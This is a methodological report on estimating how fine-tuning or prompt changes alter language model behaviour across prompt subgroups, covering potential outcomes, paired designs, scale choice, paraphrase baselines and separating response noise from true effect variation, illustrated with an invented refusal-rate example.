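# Statistical inference on how interventions change AI model behaviour across different kinds of prompts

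## Why an average effect is not enough

Developers often train an AI model further or rewrite its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives), and then want to know how the change affected its behaviour. They usually run an evaluation, in which they score the model's responses to a fixed set of prompts and compare the mean score with and without the change. Statisticians in medicine and social policy have long known that an average effect can combine very different effects on different people. They call this variation treatment effect heterogeneity, and it also occurs across prompts.

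This report uses an invented example throughout. A company fine-tunes a chat model (trains it a little further on new examples) to make it more cautious. The refusal rate, the share of prompts the model declines to answer, rises by 6 percentage points on average, with a rise of 9 points on medicine prompts and 3 on coding prompts. The test suite has 600 prompts in each group, made from 120 templates with 5 variants each. Variants of a template make the same request about, say, a different drug or programming language. Is the 6-point gap between medicine and coding real? If the original and fine-tuned models each answer every prompt once, the increases are 54 refusals for medicine and 18 for coding, a difference of 36 refusals.

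The average is not enough to determine this, because effects of 15 and −3 points, or of 6 and 6, would also average to 6. The average also depends on the mix of prompts. With nine coding prompts for every medicine prompt, the same fine-tuned model would show an average effect of 3.6 points. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) raises a similar concern that a model fine-tuned to average preferences may serve some groups of users badly.

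Effects that cancel out do occur in practice. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested two OpenAI models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. They ran each question 100 times with a prompt that began with "Please" and 100 times with one that began with "I order you". The differences balanced out over the whole set, but accuracy on single questions moved by up to 60 percentage points, in both directions. The paper lists the ten largest differences each way without correcting for that selection. This would normally be a reason for suspicion, but it hardly matters here because, with 100 independent runs per wording, chance typically moves such a difference by at most 7 points.

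*I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a second report from the same group, has similar results but is much weaker evidence on this point. The group added threats or offers of tips to prompts and tested them on five models. There was again little overall effect, but accuracy on single questions rose by up to 36 points and fell by up to 35. This time, however, there were only 25 runs per question. For a question that a model gets right about half the time, chance alone then typically moves the difference by about 14 points, and the largest chance movement across the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond would be nearly 40. A swing of 36 points could therefore be due to chance. The group found no reliable way to predict which prompts would affect which questions, which would be expected whether most of the swings were noise or were real but peculiar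 to each question.

### Potential outcomes

We need to define an effect on a single prompt before asking whether two effects differ. Holland (1986) set out the standard definition in *Statistics and Causal Inference* and credited it largely to the statistician Donald Rubin. Each unit, such as a patient, a pupil or, here, a prompt, has two potential outcomes, the result with the treatment and the result without it. The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference between the two, so an effect is always relative to a stated alternative.

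Write Y(1) for the behaviour score with the intervention, meaning the deliberate change under study, and Y(0) for the score without it. For refusals the score is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it does not. The average effect is then

E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

where E stands for the mean over the prompt population, that is, all the prompts, with their frequencies, about which one wants to make a claim. In the invented example the estimate of this quantity is 6 points. The conditional effect, in the notation of *Stochastic Gradients under Nuisances* (2025), is

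E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

The vertical bar means "among prompts for which", and X is some feature of the prompt. The estimate is 9 points for X = medicine and 3 points for X = coding. X should describe the prompt, not the response. If we grouped results by response length, the fine-tuning could have moved prompts from one group to the other. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, a guide for people who run field experiments, warns that grouping by anything the treatment could have affected may bias the estimates.

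The gap between medicine and coding is a third quantity, the difference between two conditional effects, and it needs its own test. It is also only descriptive, because topics were not assigned to prompts at random. Even a real gap would not show why the fine-tuning has a larger effect on medicine prompts. They might be longer, or more similar to the new training examples.

For any patient or pupil, one of the two potential outcomes is always missing. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and gave the example of a fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. The child cannot also spend that year on the old programme, so the other test score can never be observed. The statistical solution is to estimate the average effect instead of the effect on each child. The mean of the individual differences equals the difference of the means, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],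 so the experimenter can estimate the first mean from some pupils and the second from others, provided the programmes are assigned carefully, most simply at random.

### Standard errors, intervals and tests

Nobody can run the whole prompt population, so all of these figures are estimates from a sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. The standard error describes how much an estimate would typically vary across repeated samples of the same size. For the mean of n independent scores, it is their standard deviation divided by the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. One of Miller's fictional models scores 65.5% on 5,000 mathematics questions, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

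A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which for that model runs from 64.1% to 66.9%. Coverage is how often a method's intervals contain the true value, and for 95% intervals it should be 95%. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that coverage is a property of a long series of intervals from valid models, not of any single interval. If an analyst's standard errors are half as large as they should be, the intervals labelled 95% contain the true value only about 67% of the time.

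A significance test measures how unusual the data would be if a hypothesis, usually "no effect", were true. It produces a P value, which is the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the one observed, given that hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation. By convention, a result is significant when P is 0.05 or less. The P value is not the probability that the hypothesis is true, and Greenland and colleagues point out that it can be small simply because another assumption fails.

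The assumption to check here is that the results are independent, meaning that knowing one does not help you predict another. Results from five variants of one template are unlikely to be independent.

The 95% interval for the invented gap of 6 points excludes zero only if the standard error is below about 3.1 points, since 1.96 times 3.1 is roughly 6. With a standard error of 2 points, the interval would run from about 2 to 10, and with 4 points, from about −2 to 14. The average effect is also 6 points, but it is much easier to establish. It is half the sum of the two group effects, while the gap is their full difference, so if the errors in the two groups are independent, the gap has exactly twice the standard error. An evaluation can therefore show clearly that the average effect is not zero without showing whether the effect differs between the groups.

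### Running both versions on the same prompt

Holland's second example, alongside the fourth-grader, is a room with a light switch. Most people would believe that they can learn both potential outcomes, light on and light off, by flicking the switch. This assumes that the outcome does not depend on when they try and that an earlier trial does not affect a later one. The second assumption clearly fails for a pupil who has already taken one arithmetic programme.

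A language model meets both assumptions almost by construction if its weights (the numbers that training sets) are fixed and it starts each time from an empty conversation. The company in the example still has the old model, so it can send each of the 1,200 prompts to both versions and take the paired difference, which is the score with the intervention minus the score without it. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses this approach, running the original and the changed model on every prompt with the same sampling settings. The intervention can also be a change to the prompt. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) rewrites polite prompts as non-polite ones and the reverse, sends both versions to GPT-4-Turbo at the same time, and compares the lengths of the responses.

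In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) had GPT-3.5-turbo play respondents to the Bank of England's household survey, each with characteristics such as age, income and region. Every simulated respondent answered with and without recent price figures in the prompt, and the difference was the effect on that individual. With the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, set to zero, the price figures raised average perceived inflation from 3.2% to 10.8% and the standard deviation of the answers from 1.75 to 3.79. An effect of the same size on everyone would have raised the mean without changing the spread, so the effect probably differed between kinds of respondent.

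Anesti and colleagues conclude that such an analysis need not rely on the potential outcomes framework at all. This slightly overstates the case, because the framework still defines the effect, even though both outcomes can now be observed. Their results also show where the comparison with a light switch can fail. They asked successive GPT models for their perception of inflation without giving any price figures, and the answers rose by about 3 points per year of release date, even among models with the same stated training cut-off. Running the "before" prompts on one release and the "after" prompts on another would therefore mix the difference between releases with the effect of the intervention.

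### What still makes inference hard

In one variant of Holland's room, the light flickers on and off for no apparent reason, so flicking the switch once proves little. Language models usually present the same problem because they draw each piece of text from a probability distribution. Even at temperature zero, Meincke and colleagues got different answers to identical prompts. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that to learn what the old model would have said, one simply runs it again, enough times to estimate the distribution of its outputs. Chatzi, Ravfogel and their co-workers argue instead that the random draws should carry over from one run to the other, which keeps the two outputs close together. Their approach requires access to the sampling method, which users of most commercial models do not have. Beckers writes about changed prompts,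 but one can rerun a changed model just as easily.

The dispute makes no difference to average and conditional effects, because these depend only on each version's own probabilities. Suppose the old model refuses a certain prompt 40% of the time and the new one 50%. The effect is 10 percentage points on either view, but the share of responses that change depends on the view. It is half if the two runs are independent, and perhaps as low as a tenth if they share their randomness. Either way, one response from each version gives very little information about that particular prompt.

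The choice of prompts adds uncertainty too. Repeated runs could establish the refusal probability of each of the 1,200 prompts almost exactly, but those prompts are only a sample of the medicine and coding requests that the claim covers. *New Report*, a summary of statistical guidance published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals are wider for the latter, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not across the wider universe. Uncertainty grows further when prompts share a template, because 600 related prompts can carry much less information than 600 unrelated ones.

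The company also fine-tuned its model only once. Training again on the same data in a different order would have produced a somewhat different model, so a claim about the fine-tuning method in general rests on a single run, no matter how many prompts are used.

The score can also be wrong. Deciding whether a long, hedged answer counts as a refusal takes judgement, and developers often leave that to another language model. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) consider a judge model that is biased towards long responses, with no human ratings to check it against. In that case, more data makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the bias.

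Finally, sometimes nobody ran both versions. Records of ordinary use contain only one response per request, from whichever model handled it, so we face the fundamental problem of causal inference, that we cannot observe how another model would have responded to the same request. Frauen and colleagues describe a router, a program that assigns each request to one of several models. Their router sends harder requests to the larger model. Comparing the logged results without adjusting for difficulty can then make the larger model look worse simply because its requests were harder.

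## Defining the intervention, the prompts and the scale

Before collecting any data, evaluators need to decide what counts as the intervention, which prompts the claim covers, how to divide those prompts into subgroups and on what scale to measure a change. A larger sample does not make up for leaving these choices open, and after seeing the data it is tempting to choose whatever makes the result look most interesting. In the invented example, the choice of scale alone determines whether the effect differs between medicine and coding.

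### The intervention

The company is comparing two fixed models, so it knows what it changed, but it can't be sure that something more general, such as "training for caution", caused the result. The length and tone of the new examples may have contributed, and perhaps any extra training would have raised the refusal rate a little. The company could test this by fine-tuning the original model on the same number of examples without the cautious content and using that model as a comparison.

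In counterfactual prompting, an evaluator changes one detail of a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and attributes any change in the output to that detail. But changing the gender also changes some of the words, and a language model's output often varies with wording even when the meaning stays the same, so the new wording may explain some or all of the change.

*Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernan, 2011) illustrates the general problem with surgery. If Y(1, k) is a patient's outcome after an operation by surgeon k, then "the effect of surgery" on that patient has a single value only if Y(1, k) is the same for every k, a condition called treatment variation irrelevance. When the condition fails, it is still possible to estimate the average effect over the surgeons whom patients would actually get. That average is often the right quantity for policy,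 because the best surgeon cannot do every operation. The equivalent for prompts is an average over the wordings that users would actually write. Testing a single wording, like studying a single surgeon, may not give that average.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show how much the choice of comparison can matter. They used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, excluding those where gender was clinically relevant. When they swapped the patient's gender, a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions. They then had another language model reword one sentence of each original question, keeping the meaning and changing about the same share of tokens (word pieces) as the gender swap had. This changed 14.1% of the answers. The difference is about 7 questions out of 919 (P = 0.27).

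The abstract omits the result for a larger model, which has 70 billion parameters. The gender swap changed 7.4% of that model's answers and the rewording changed 6.0%, with a P value of 0.038. This is some evidence that the larger model reacts to gender, though much less than the raw 7.4% suggests.

The rewording serves as a baseline, rather like a placebo. Write p for the original prompt, p′ for the prompt with the targeted edit and p″ for the paraphrase. For each prompt Yang and colleagues compute

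Δ = d(p, p′) − d(p, p″)

where d measures how far the model's probabilities for the possible answers have moved. A one-sided paired t-test then checks whether the mean of Δ is above zero. Some questions are easy to upset with any edit, and taking the difference within each question removes much of that variation. For the share of changed answers they use a bootstrap, which means drawing questions at random with replacement, many times over, and recalculating the result each time. Each draw keeps the gender swap and the paraphrase of a question together.

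The probabilities are more informative than the answers. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the model's behaviour has changed, but its most likely answer is still "yes". However, the providers of many commercial models do not release these probabilities, which are also of little use for open-ended responses.

The paraphrase also needs to change about as much text as the edit it is compared with. On two yes/no questions about patients, rewording 5% of the tokens changed 5–6% of a small Llama model's answers, and rewording 60% changed 13–14%. Comparing a light edit with a heavy paraphrase would therefore understate the edit's importance, and the reverse would overstate it.

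Yang and colleagues then reanalysed MedPerturb, a dataset whose creators had concluded that gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence human experts. It has 100 patient descriptions, each with three yes/no questions about what the patient should do. The edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added hedges such as "maybe", or added colourful language. With two models and five measures of change, there were 120 tests. After a correction for multiple tests, 5 were significant, all of them for colourful language on the smaller model and none for gender.

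The five positive results need some caution because the paraphrase baseline was too easy to beat. Adding colourful language often changed more than half of the description, and the paraphrasing model could not always change as much. For edits above 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the target, and all the others changed too little. This shortfall does not explain the null results for gender, where 98% of the paraphrases were on target.

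Running the same prompt repeatedly is a weaker control than paraphrasing it. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling did, but in 12 of those 14 it did not clearly change them more than the paraphrase did. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may be partly due to the two tests using different statistics.

The method can still detect effects. When the patient's gender was swapped and the small Llama model was asked "Is this patient male?", it changed its answer 87% of the time, 84 percentage points more than with a paraphrase. In a harder test, two Qwen3 models were asked to name the profession in 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses from the Bias-in-Bios dataset. Changing a man's biography into a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "nurse")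 by about 0.5. The larger model's P value was far below 10⁻²⁰, yet the swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did, because the model usually gave one profession a very high probability.

### What a paraphrase baseline cannot settle

The Bias-in-Bios result depended on measuring the direction of the change. Paraphrases may push a model either way, so their effects tend to cancel, while a bias pushes consistently one way. A test that uses only the size of the change loses this information. Suppose that rewording typically moves the log-odds by 1 unit and gender independently moves them by 0.5. A gender swap changes both the wording and the gender, so it moves the log-odds by about √(1² + 0.5²), or 1.12. That is only 12% more than rewording alone, a difference that is easy to miss in 100 prompts.

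A null result therefore means only that the test did not distinguish the edit from a paraphrase; the model may still respond to gender or race. Yang and colleagues also tested two Llama models on DiscrimEval, a set of yes/no decisions about people described by age, race and gender. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised the larger model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. None of the 14 demographic comparisons was significant against the paraphrase baseline. But the tests used only 70 scenarios and did not account for the direction of the change, so this is weak evidence of equal treatment.

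A paraphrase is not always neutral. Yang and colleagues point out that even small changes of wording in a medical description can shift the emphasis or make other diagnoses more plausible. If the effect of an edit is compared with that of a paraphrase, a paraphrase that changes the meaning makes the edit's effect too hard to detect.

The baseline also cannot show which part of an edit matters. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, tests the parts separately. Its main comparison changes both the patient's gender and first name, while other versions change only the gender or only the name, for example from Keisha to Aaliyah, both names of Black women. The name-only version is also a useful baseline because it changes the text but not the patient's race or gender.

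Another approach, used in *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), is to rewrite the text twice. The paper studies reward models, which score responses during training. In one experiment, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated the effect of beginning with a vowel, which should be close to zero. GPT-4o corrected the typos whenever it rewrote a review, so comparing originals with rewrites made beginning with a vowel appear to lower the score. One review scored −7.6 with its typos and −5.6 when rewritten to begin with a consonant. It still scored −5.6 when rewritten again to begin with a vowel, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero.

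This method works if the incidental changes are the same in both directions and their effect on the score is additive, with no interaction with the feature under study. It should carry over to prompts, but the first assumption would fail if the rewriter tidied the text more when making a patient female than when making a patient male.

The effect of even a perfect edit depends on the rest of the text. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2025) defines the isolated effect of a feature as its average effect when the surrounding text has the same distribution with and without the feature. The evaluator has to choose that distribution, and the choice can change the effect.

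### The prompt population

An intervention's average effect depends on the mix of prompts, and the mix in a benchmark is usually an accident of how someone built it. Kaur (2026) similarly argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate depends on how evaluators sample prompts and score responses, as well as on the model.

Test prompts can also look unlike real ones. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) used a linear probe, a simple classifier, to sort prompts by whether they resembled tests or real use. Only 14.8% of the original test prompts resembled real use by this measure. Targeted rewriting raised this to 26.4%, while random edits raised it only to 15.1%. The percentages depend on the probe's threshold, but most of the prompts still looked like tests after rewriting.

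If the mix is the only problem, the solution is simple. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, give the formula for moving an average effect to a new population:

average effect in the target = sum over subgroups of (share in the target × conditional effect)

The table applies it to the invented example, where the conditional effects are 9 points for medicine and 3 for coding. The last column assumes that the two estimates are independent and equally precise.

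| Prompt population | Medicine | Coding | Average effect | Standard error, relative to the test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | 50% | 50% | 6.0 points | 1.00 |
| General assistant | 25% | 75% | 4.5 points | 1.12 |
| Coding assistant | 10% | 90% | 3.6 points | 1.28 |
| Health service | 90% | 10% | 8.4 points | 1.28 |

The standard error rises because the reweighted average relies mostly on half of the data. A company that knows its users mainly ask about coding should therefore put more coding prompts in the suite from the start.

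The formula assumes that the conditional effects are the same in the suite and in real use. That may be false even for a single topic. The 9 points for medicine are an average over 120 templates, and if questions about drug doses are far more common in real use than in the suite, the effect on real medicine prompts could be quite different. Reweighting also cannot give the effect for a subgroup missing from the suite. If 10% of real requests concern medicine, 50% coding and 40% something else, the average effect is 2.4 points plus 0.4 times the unmeasured effect on the remaining requests. If that effect is between 0 and 9 points, the average is between 2.4 and 6.

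Sometimes the mix of prompts hardly affects the result. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) compared models on MMLU, a benchmark covering many academic subjects, under three weightings fixed in advance. One counted every subject equally, one counted every question equally, and one gave double weight to scientific and quantitative subjects. The best model led the second-best by between 9.8 and 10.7 points under all three. Researchers have to test whether the mix matters in each case, and a comparison between two models can be stable even when the effect of an intervention is not.

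### The subgroups

The prompt's topic, language and length are valid ways to define subgroups because they describe the prompt and not the response. If a language model assigns the topic labels, its input should include only the prompt, because a refusal in the response might influence the label.

To see what goes wrong when subgroups depend on the response, suppose the fine-tuning has the same effect on every prompt. The old model has a 20% chance of refusing each of the 1,200 prompts and the new model has a 26% chance, and the runs are independent. All refusals are short, and so are a fifth of the other responses. The table shows what an analyst would find, on average, after grouping the prompts by their responses.

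| Group | Prompts | Old model refuses | New model refuses | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New response is short | 490 | 20% | 64% | +44 points |
| New response is long | 710 | 20% | 0% | −20 points |
| Old model refused | 240 | 100% | 26% | −74 points |
| Old model answered | 960 | 0% | 26% | +26 points |

The true effect is 6 points in every row. The estimates in the first two rows are wrong because the new response determines both the group and the score.

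The error in the last two rows is harder to spot, because the fine-tuning cannot have affected the old model's responses. The same random refusal determines a prompt's group and is also used to calculate its paired difference. A prompt that the old model happened to refuse will usually get an answer next time, from either model. Analysts can still ask whether the fine-tuning has more effect on prompts that the old model tends to refuse, but they should define the groups with one set of runs of the old model and calculate the differences with another. In this example, both groups would then show an effect of 6 points, apart from sampling error.

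It often helps to group prompts by whether a change in behaviour would be acceptable. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that standard alignment training improved responses overall but widened the differences in quality between demographic groups. They evaluated cases where the demographic information is relevant to the answer separately. A patient's sex should affect some diagnoses, so an average over both kinds of prompt would mix appropriate changes with bias.

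### The scale

Suppose an intervention multiplies the odds of a refusal by 1.5. A prompt with a 50% chance of refusal has odds of 1, which become 1.5, a probability of 60%. A prompt with a 5% chance has odds of about 0.053, which become 0.079, a probability of about 7.3%. The same effect on the odds scale is therefore an increase of 10 percentage points for the first prompt and about 2.3 for the second.

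Whether an effect differs between groups depends on the scale used to measure it, so a claim that effects differ is incomplete without the scale. In a medical example from Colnet and colleagues, a treatment for high blood pressure multiplied the risk of a stroke by 0.6 both in patients at moderate risk (20% over five years) and in those at mild risk (1.5%). The absolute reduction was 8 percentage points for the first group and 0.6 for the second, so doctors would have to treat 13 patients at moderate risk to prevent one stroke, but 167 at mild risk.

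In the invented example, suppose the old model refused 30% of medicine prompts and 10% of coding prompts.

| | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate before | 30% | 10% |
| Refusal rate after | 39% | 13% |
| Difference | 9 points | 3 points |
| Ratio of refusal rates | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Ratio of answer rates | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Odds ratio | 1.49 | 1.34 |

The effect is three times as large for medicine when measured in percentage points, but identical when measured as a ratio of refusal rates. If we count answers instead of refusals, the ratios are no longer equal. The odds ratio avoids this dependence on which outcome is counted, because swapping the two outcomes only replaces it with its reciprocal.

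The difference is the right scale for questions about consequences, such as how many more users the model will turn away. It is also the easiest to work with, because it equals the mean of the paired differences. The ratio is not the mean of the paired ratios, and the ratio for a single prompt that the old model answered would require dividing by zero.

Ratios suit rare behaviours, where any difference in percentage points is tiny, and they can help predict the effect in a population with a different starting rate. They can also mislead, because they don't show the absolute size of the effect. Halving a harm rate of 1% prevents 5,000 harmful responses per million, while halving a rate of 0.001% prevents 5.

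Odds or log-odds can show whether an intervention affects the model equally strongly on prompts with different baseline rates. If the model already refuses a prompt 98% of the time, its refusal rate can't rise by 6 points, but its log-odds can still change. The intervention in the Bias-in-Bios result likewise had a consistent effect but rarely changed the model's answer.

The overall odds ratio also need not lie between those of the subgroups. In a hypothetical trial that Colnet and colleagues describe, the outcome rises from 20% to 60% among women and from 0.6% to 3.5% among everyone else. The odds go up about sixfold in each group, but only 3.9-fold in the whole population, where women are one in eleven. This is a property of odds ratios rather than a fault in the data, and it means the reweighting formula above does not work for them. One has to reweight the refusal rates before and after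 the intervention, and then calculate the odds ratio from the reweighted rates.

All of these measures agree on whether a rate rose, fell or stayed the same. If the fine-tuning had raised refusals on medicine prompts but lowered them on coding prompts, or left coding unchanged, the effects would therefore differ on every scale. In the invented example both rates rose, so the company has to choose a scale. It wants to know how many more requests its model will refuse, so it should test the gap of 6 percentage points. It should also publish the four refusal rates so that a reader with a different question can calculate the ratios.

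## Pairing and repeated sampling

The company wants to know whether refusals rose more on medicine prompts than on coding prompts, and it pays for every response. With 2,400 responses, it can run 1,200 prompts once through each version of the model, or 300 prompts four times through each. It can also give the two versions the same prompts or different ones. These choices have a large effect on the standard error but do not change the quantity being estimated.

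### More prompts or more repeats

Suppose a model refuses a given prompt with probability p. A single response scores 1 or 0, with a variance of p(1 − p), and averaging K independent responses divides that variance by K. But p also differs from prompt to prompt, and extra responses to the same prompts do nothing about that. By the law of total variance the two parts add up, so for n independent prompts

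Var(mean score) = [ Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] / K ] / n

The first part is prompt variation and the second is response noise.

Miller considers a case where p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Prompt variation is then 1/12, and response noise is 1/6 for a single response. Compared with K = 1, K = 2 cuts the total variance by a third and K = 4 cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

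These savings assume that the number of prompts stays the same, so K = 4 costs four times as many calls. With a fixed budget of B calls per version, n is B/K and the variance becomes

[ K × Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] ] / B

which rises with K. In Miller's case, 300 prompts run four times give twice the variance of 1,200 prompts run once. If new prompts are free, it is better to use new prompts than to repeat old ones.

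Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same on MMLU. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of using the same budget for new questions first and then new wordings. Much of the increase comes from covering only a third as many questions, which multiplies the error by about √3, or 1.7, if the model nearly always gives the same answer when a question is repeated.

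One response per prompt is also enough for a valid standard error when the claim covers a wider population of prompts, because the spread of the scores already includes both variation between prompts and response noise. NIST points out that the usual formula gives intervals that are too wide for a claim about a fixed benchmark, where only response noise matters. To narrow them, an evaluator has to know how much of the spread is response noise, which cannot be estimated from one response per prompt.

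Repeating some of the prompts can be enough. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) runs each of 880 coding tasks once and a random 220 of them a second time, for 1,100 runs in total. If the two runs of a task rarely disagree, the interval can be narrower. In 15 of 16 model configurations, this design gave narrower intervals on average than choosing 1,100 runs at random, with a median reduction of 31%.

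### Why pairing helps

The variance of the difference between two scores is

Var(new − old) = Var(new) + Var(old) − 2 Cov(new, old)

If the two versions answer different prompts, the covariance is zero. If they answer the same prompts, it is usually positive, because a prompt that one version tends to refuse is often one that the other tends to refuse too. With K responses from each version, the variance of the mean paired difference is

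[ Var(p_new − p_old) + ( E[p_new(1 − p_new)] + E[p_old(1 − p_old)] ) / K ] / n

The first term is now the variance of the true effect across prompts. Differences in the prompts' baseline refusal rates cancel. The paired standard error is the standard deviation of the n paired differences divided by √n.

Miller recommends this for any comparison of two models on the same questions. When both scores have the same variance, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a share equal to their correlation. (Miller's worked example has a correlation of 0.5 and reports a reduction of a third, but the formula gives a half, from 1/6 to 1/12.)

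In the invented example, suppose 114 medicine prompts went from an answer to a refusal and 60 went the other way, a net rise of 54. For coding prompts, the counts are 48 and 30, a net rise of 18. The variance of the medicine differences is 174/600 − 0.09², or 0.282, which gives a standard error of 2.17 points. The standard error for coding is 1.47 points. The table shows the standard error of the gap between the two groups under several designs. The rows with four responses use estimates of response noise given below.

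| Design | Total calls | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts for each version, one response each | 2,400 | 3.3 points |
| Same 1,200 prompts, one response from each version | 2,400 | 2.6 points |
| Same 300 prompts, four responses from each version | 2,400 | 3.4 points |
| Same 1,200 prompts, four responses from each version | 9,600 | 1.7 points |
| Same 4,800 prompts, one response from each version | 9,600 | 1.3 points |

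The 95% interval for the 6-point gap runs from −0.5 to 12.5 when comparing separate averages and from 0.9 to 11.1 with pairing. Pairing therefore makes the gap significant without extra calls. The paired analysis still treats variants of the same template as independent.

### How large the two parts are in practice

Miller set out the method but did not measure how much it helps. Wang (2025) measured this for more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, and found that response noise is usually larger than prompt variation in paired comparisons. Models of similar ability tend to do badly on the same questions, so pairing cancels most of the differences between questions but not the randomness of the responses.

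HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, shows what this means for a model that solves about half of them.

| Method | Smallest difference with P < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Separate averages, one response per problem | 11 points |
| Separate averages, many responses per problem | 8 points |
| Paired differences, one response per problem | 8 points |
| Paired differences, many responses per problem | 2–4 points |

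Pairing and averaging each help a little alone and a lot together, because each removes a different part of the variance.

Wang's result also changes the advice on how to divide a fixed budget between questions and repeated responses. In one comparison of two training runs from the same starting model, the standard error due to the questions was about a sixth of that due to the responses. Using a quarter as many questions, with four responses each instead of one, would raise the variance by only 8%. This doesn't contradict Messing, whose MMLU test estimated each model's score rather than the difference between models, so differences in question difficulty did not cancel.

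I expect most fine-tuned models to resemble their originals at least as closely as Wang's pairs resemble each other, but this may not hold for refusals, because all of Wang's benchmarks score correct answers. Even with pairing, the prompt part of the variance is also large if an intervention affects some prompts much more than others.

A safety-training experiment shows how much pairing and repeated sampling help with a behaviour closer to refusals. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) trained a small reasoning model to be safer and sampled eight responses to each of 200 harmful requests before and after training. Unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, with a 95% interval for the paired difference from −7.6 to −3.5 points. The standard error was therefore about 1 point. With one response per request and no pairing, it would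 have been about 3.3 points, too large to detect a fall of 5.5 points.

The fall was 7.4 points on one of the two benchmarks that supplied the requests and 3.6 points on the other, a gap of 3.8 points. Each benchmark supplied half the requests, so, as with medicine and coding, the gap's standard error is about twice that of the average effect, or 2.1 points. The gap is therefore not significant.

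### Separating true differences in effect from response noise

The spread of paired differences across prompts includes sampling noise, so it overstates how much the effect varies. The fine-tuning in the previous section raised the chance of refusal from 20% to 26% on every prompt, so the true effect was 6 points everywhere. With one response per prompt from each version, about 21% of prompts would go from an answer to a refusal and 15% from a refusal to an answer, and a histogram would show differences of +100 and −100 points. Even with ten responses per prompt from each version, the differences would have a standard deviation of 19 points.

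The same mistake occurs in medicine. *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* uses a simulated trial to show how researchers can label treated patients "responders" and "non-responders" because some improved more than others, even though outcomes also vary in the placebo group. Araujo, Julious and Senn (2016), in *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*, explain that researchers can separate real differences in response from other variation by giving each patient both treatments several times.

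The correction subtracts an estimate of the response noise from the variance of the paired differences. If a version refuses a share q of its K responses to a prompt, the estimated variance of q is q(1 − q)/(K − 1). The noise estimate is the sum of the two versions' estimated variances, averaged over all prompts.

Suppose the company runs every medicine prompt four times through each version. On one prompt, the old model refuses once and the new model twice, so the refusal rate rises by 25 points. The estimated response variance is 0.25 × 0.75/3 + 0.5 × 0.5/3 = 0.146, which gives a standard error of 38 points for this prompt. Many other prompts get the same result every time and add nothing to the estimated response variance. The table gives invented results for all 600 prompts.

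| | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Observed paired differences | 0.117 | 34 points |
| Response noise | 0.055 | 23 points |
| True effects (observed minus noise) | 0.062 | 25 points |

The effect varies across medicine prompts, but less than it appears to in the histogram. With only one response per version, the observed standard deviation would have been 53 points, more than twice the true one, and there would have been no way to estimate the noise.

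Adding prompts does not make up for skipping the subtraction, because every prompt adds the same upward bias on average. Wang tested this on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, with five responses per question. Without the subtraction, the estimated variance between questions was typically off by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. With the subtraction, the estimate can be slightly negative when the true spread is small, which means that the data show no heterogeneity beyond the noise.

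Response noise biases the spread and the extremes of the observed differences, but not the average for medicine or coding. Araujo and colleagues describe shrinkage estimates, which combine a patient's own results with everyone else's, and the same method can estimate the effect on a single prompt. In the table, true effects make up 53% of the observed variance, so a medicine prompt's own difference gets a weight of 0.53 and the medicine average of 9 points gets a weight of 0.47. A prompt with an observed rise of 50 points then has an estimated effect of about 31 points.

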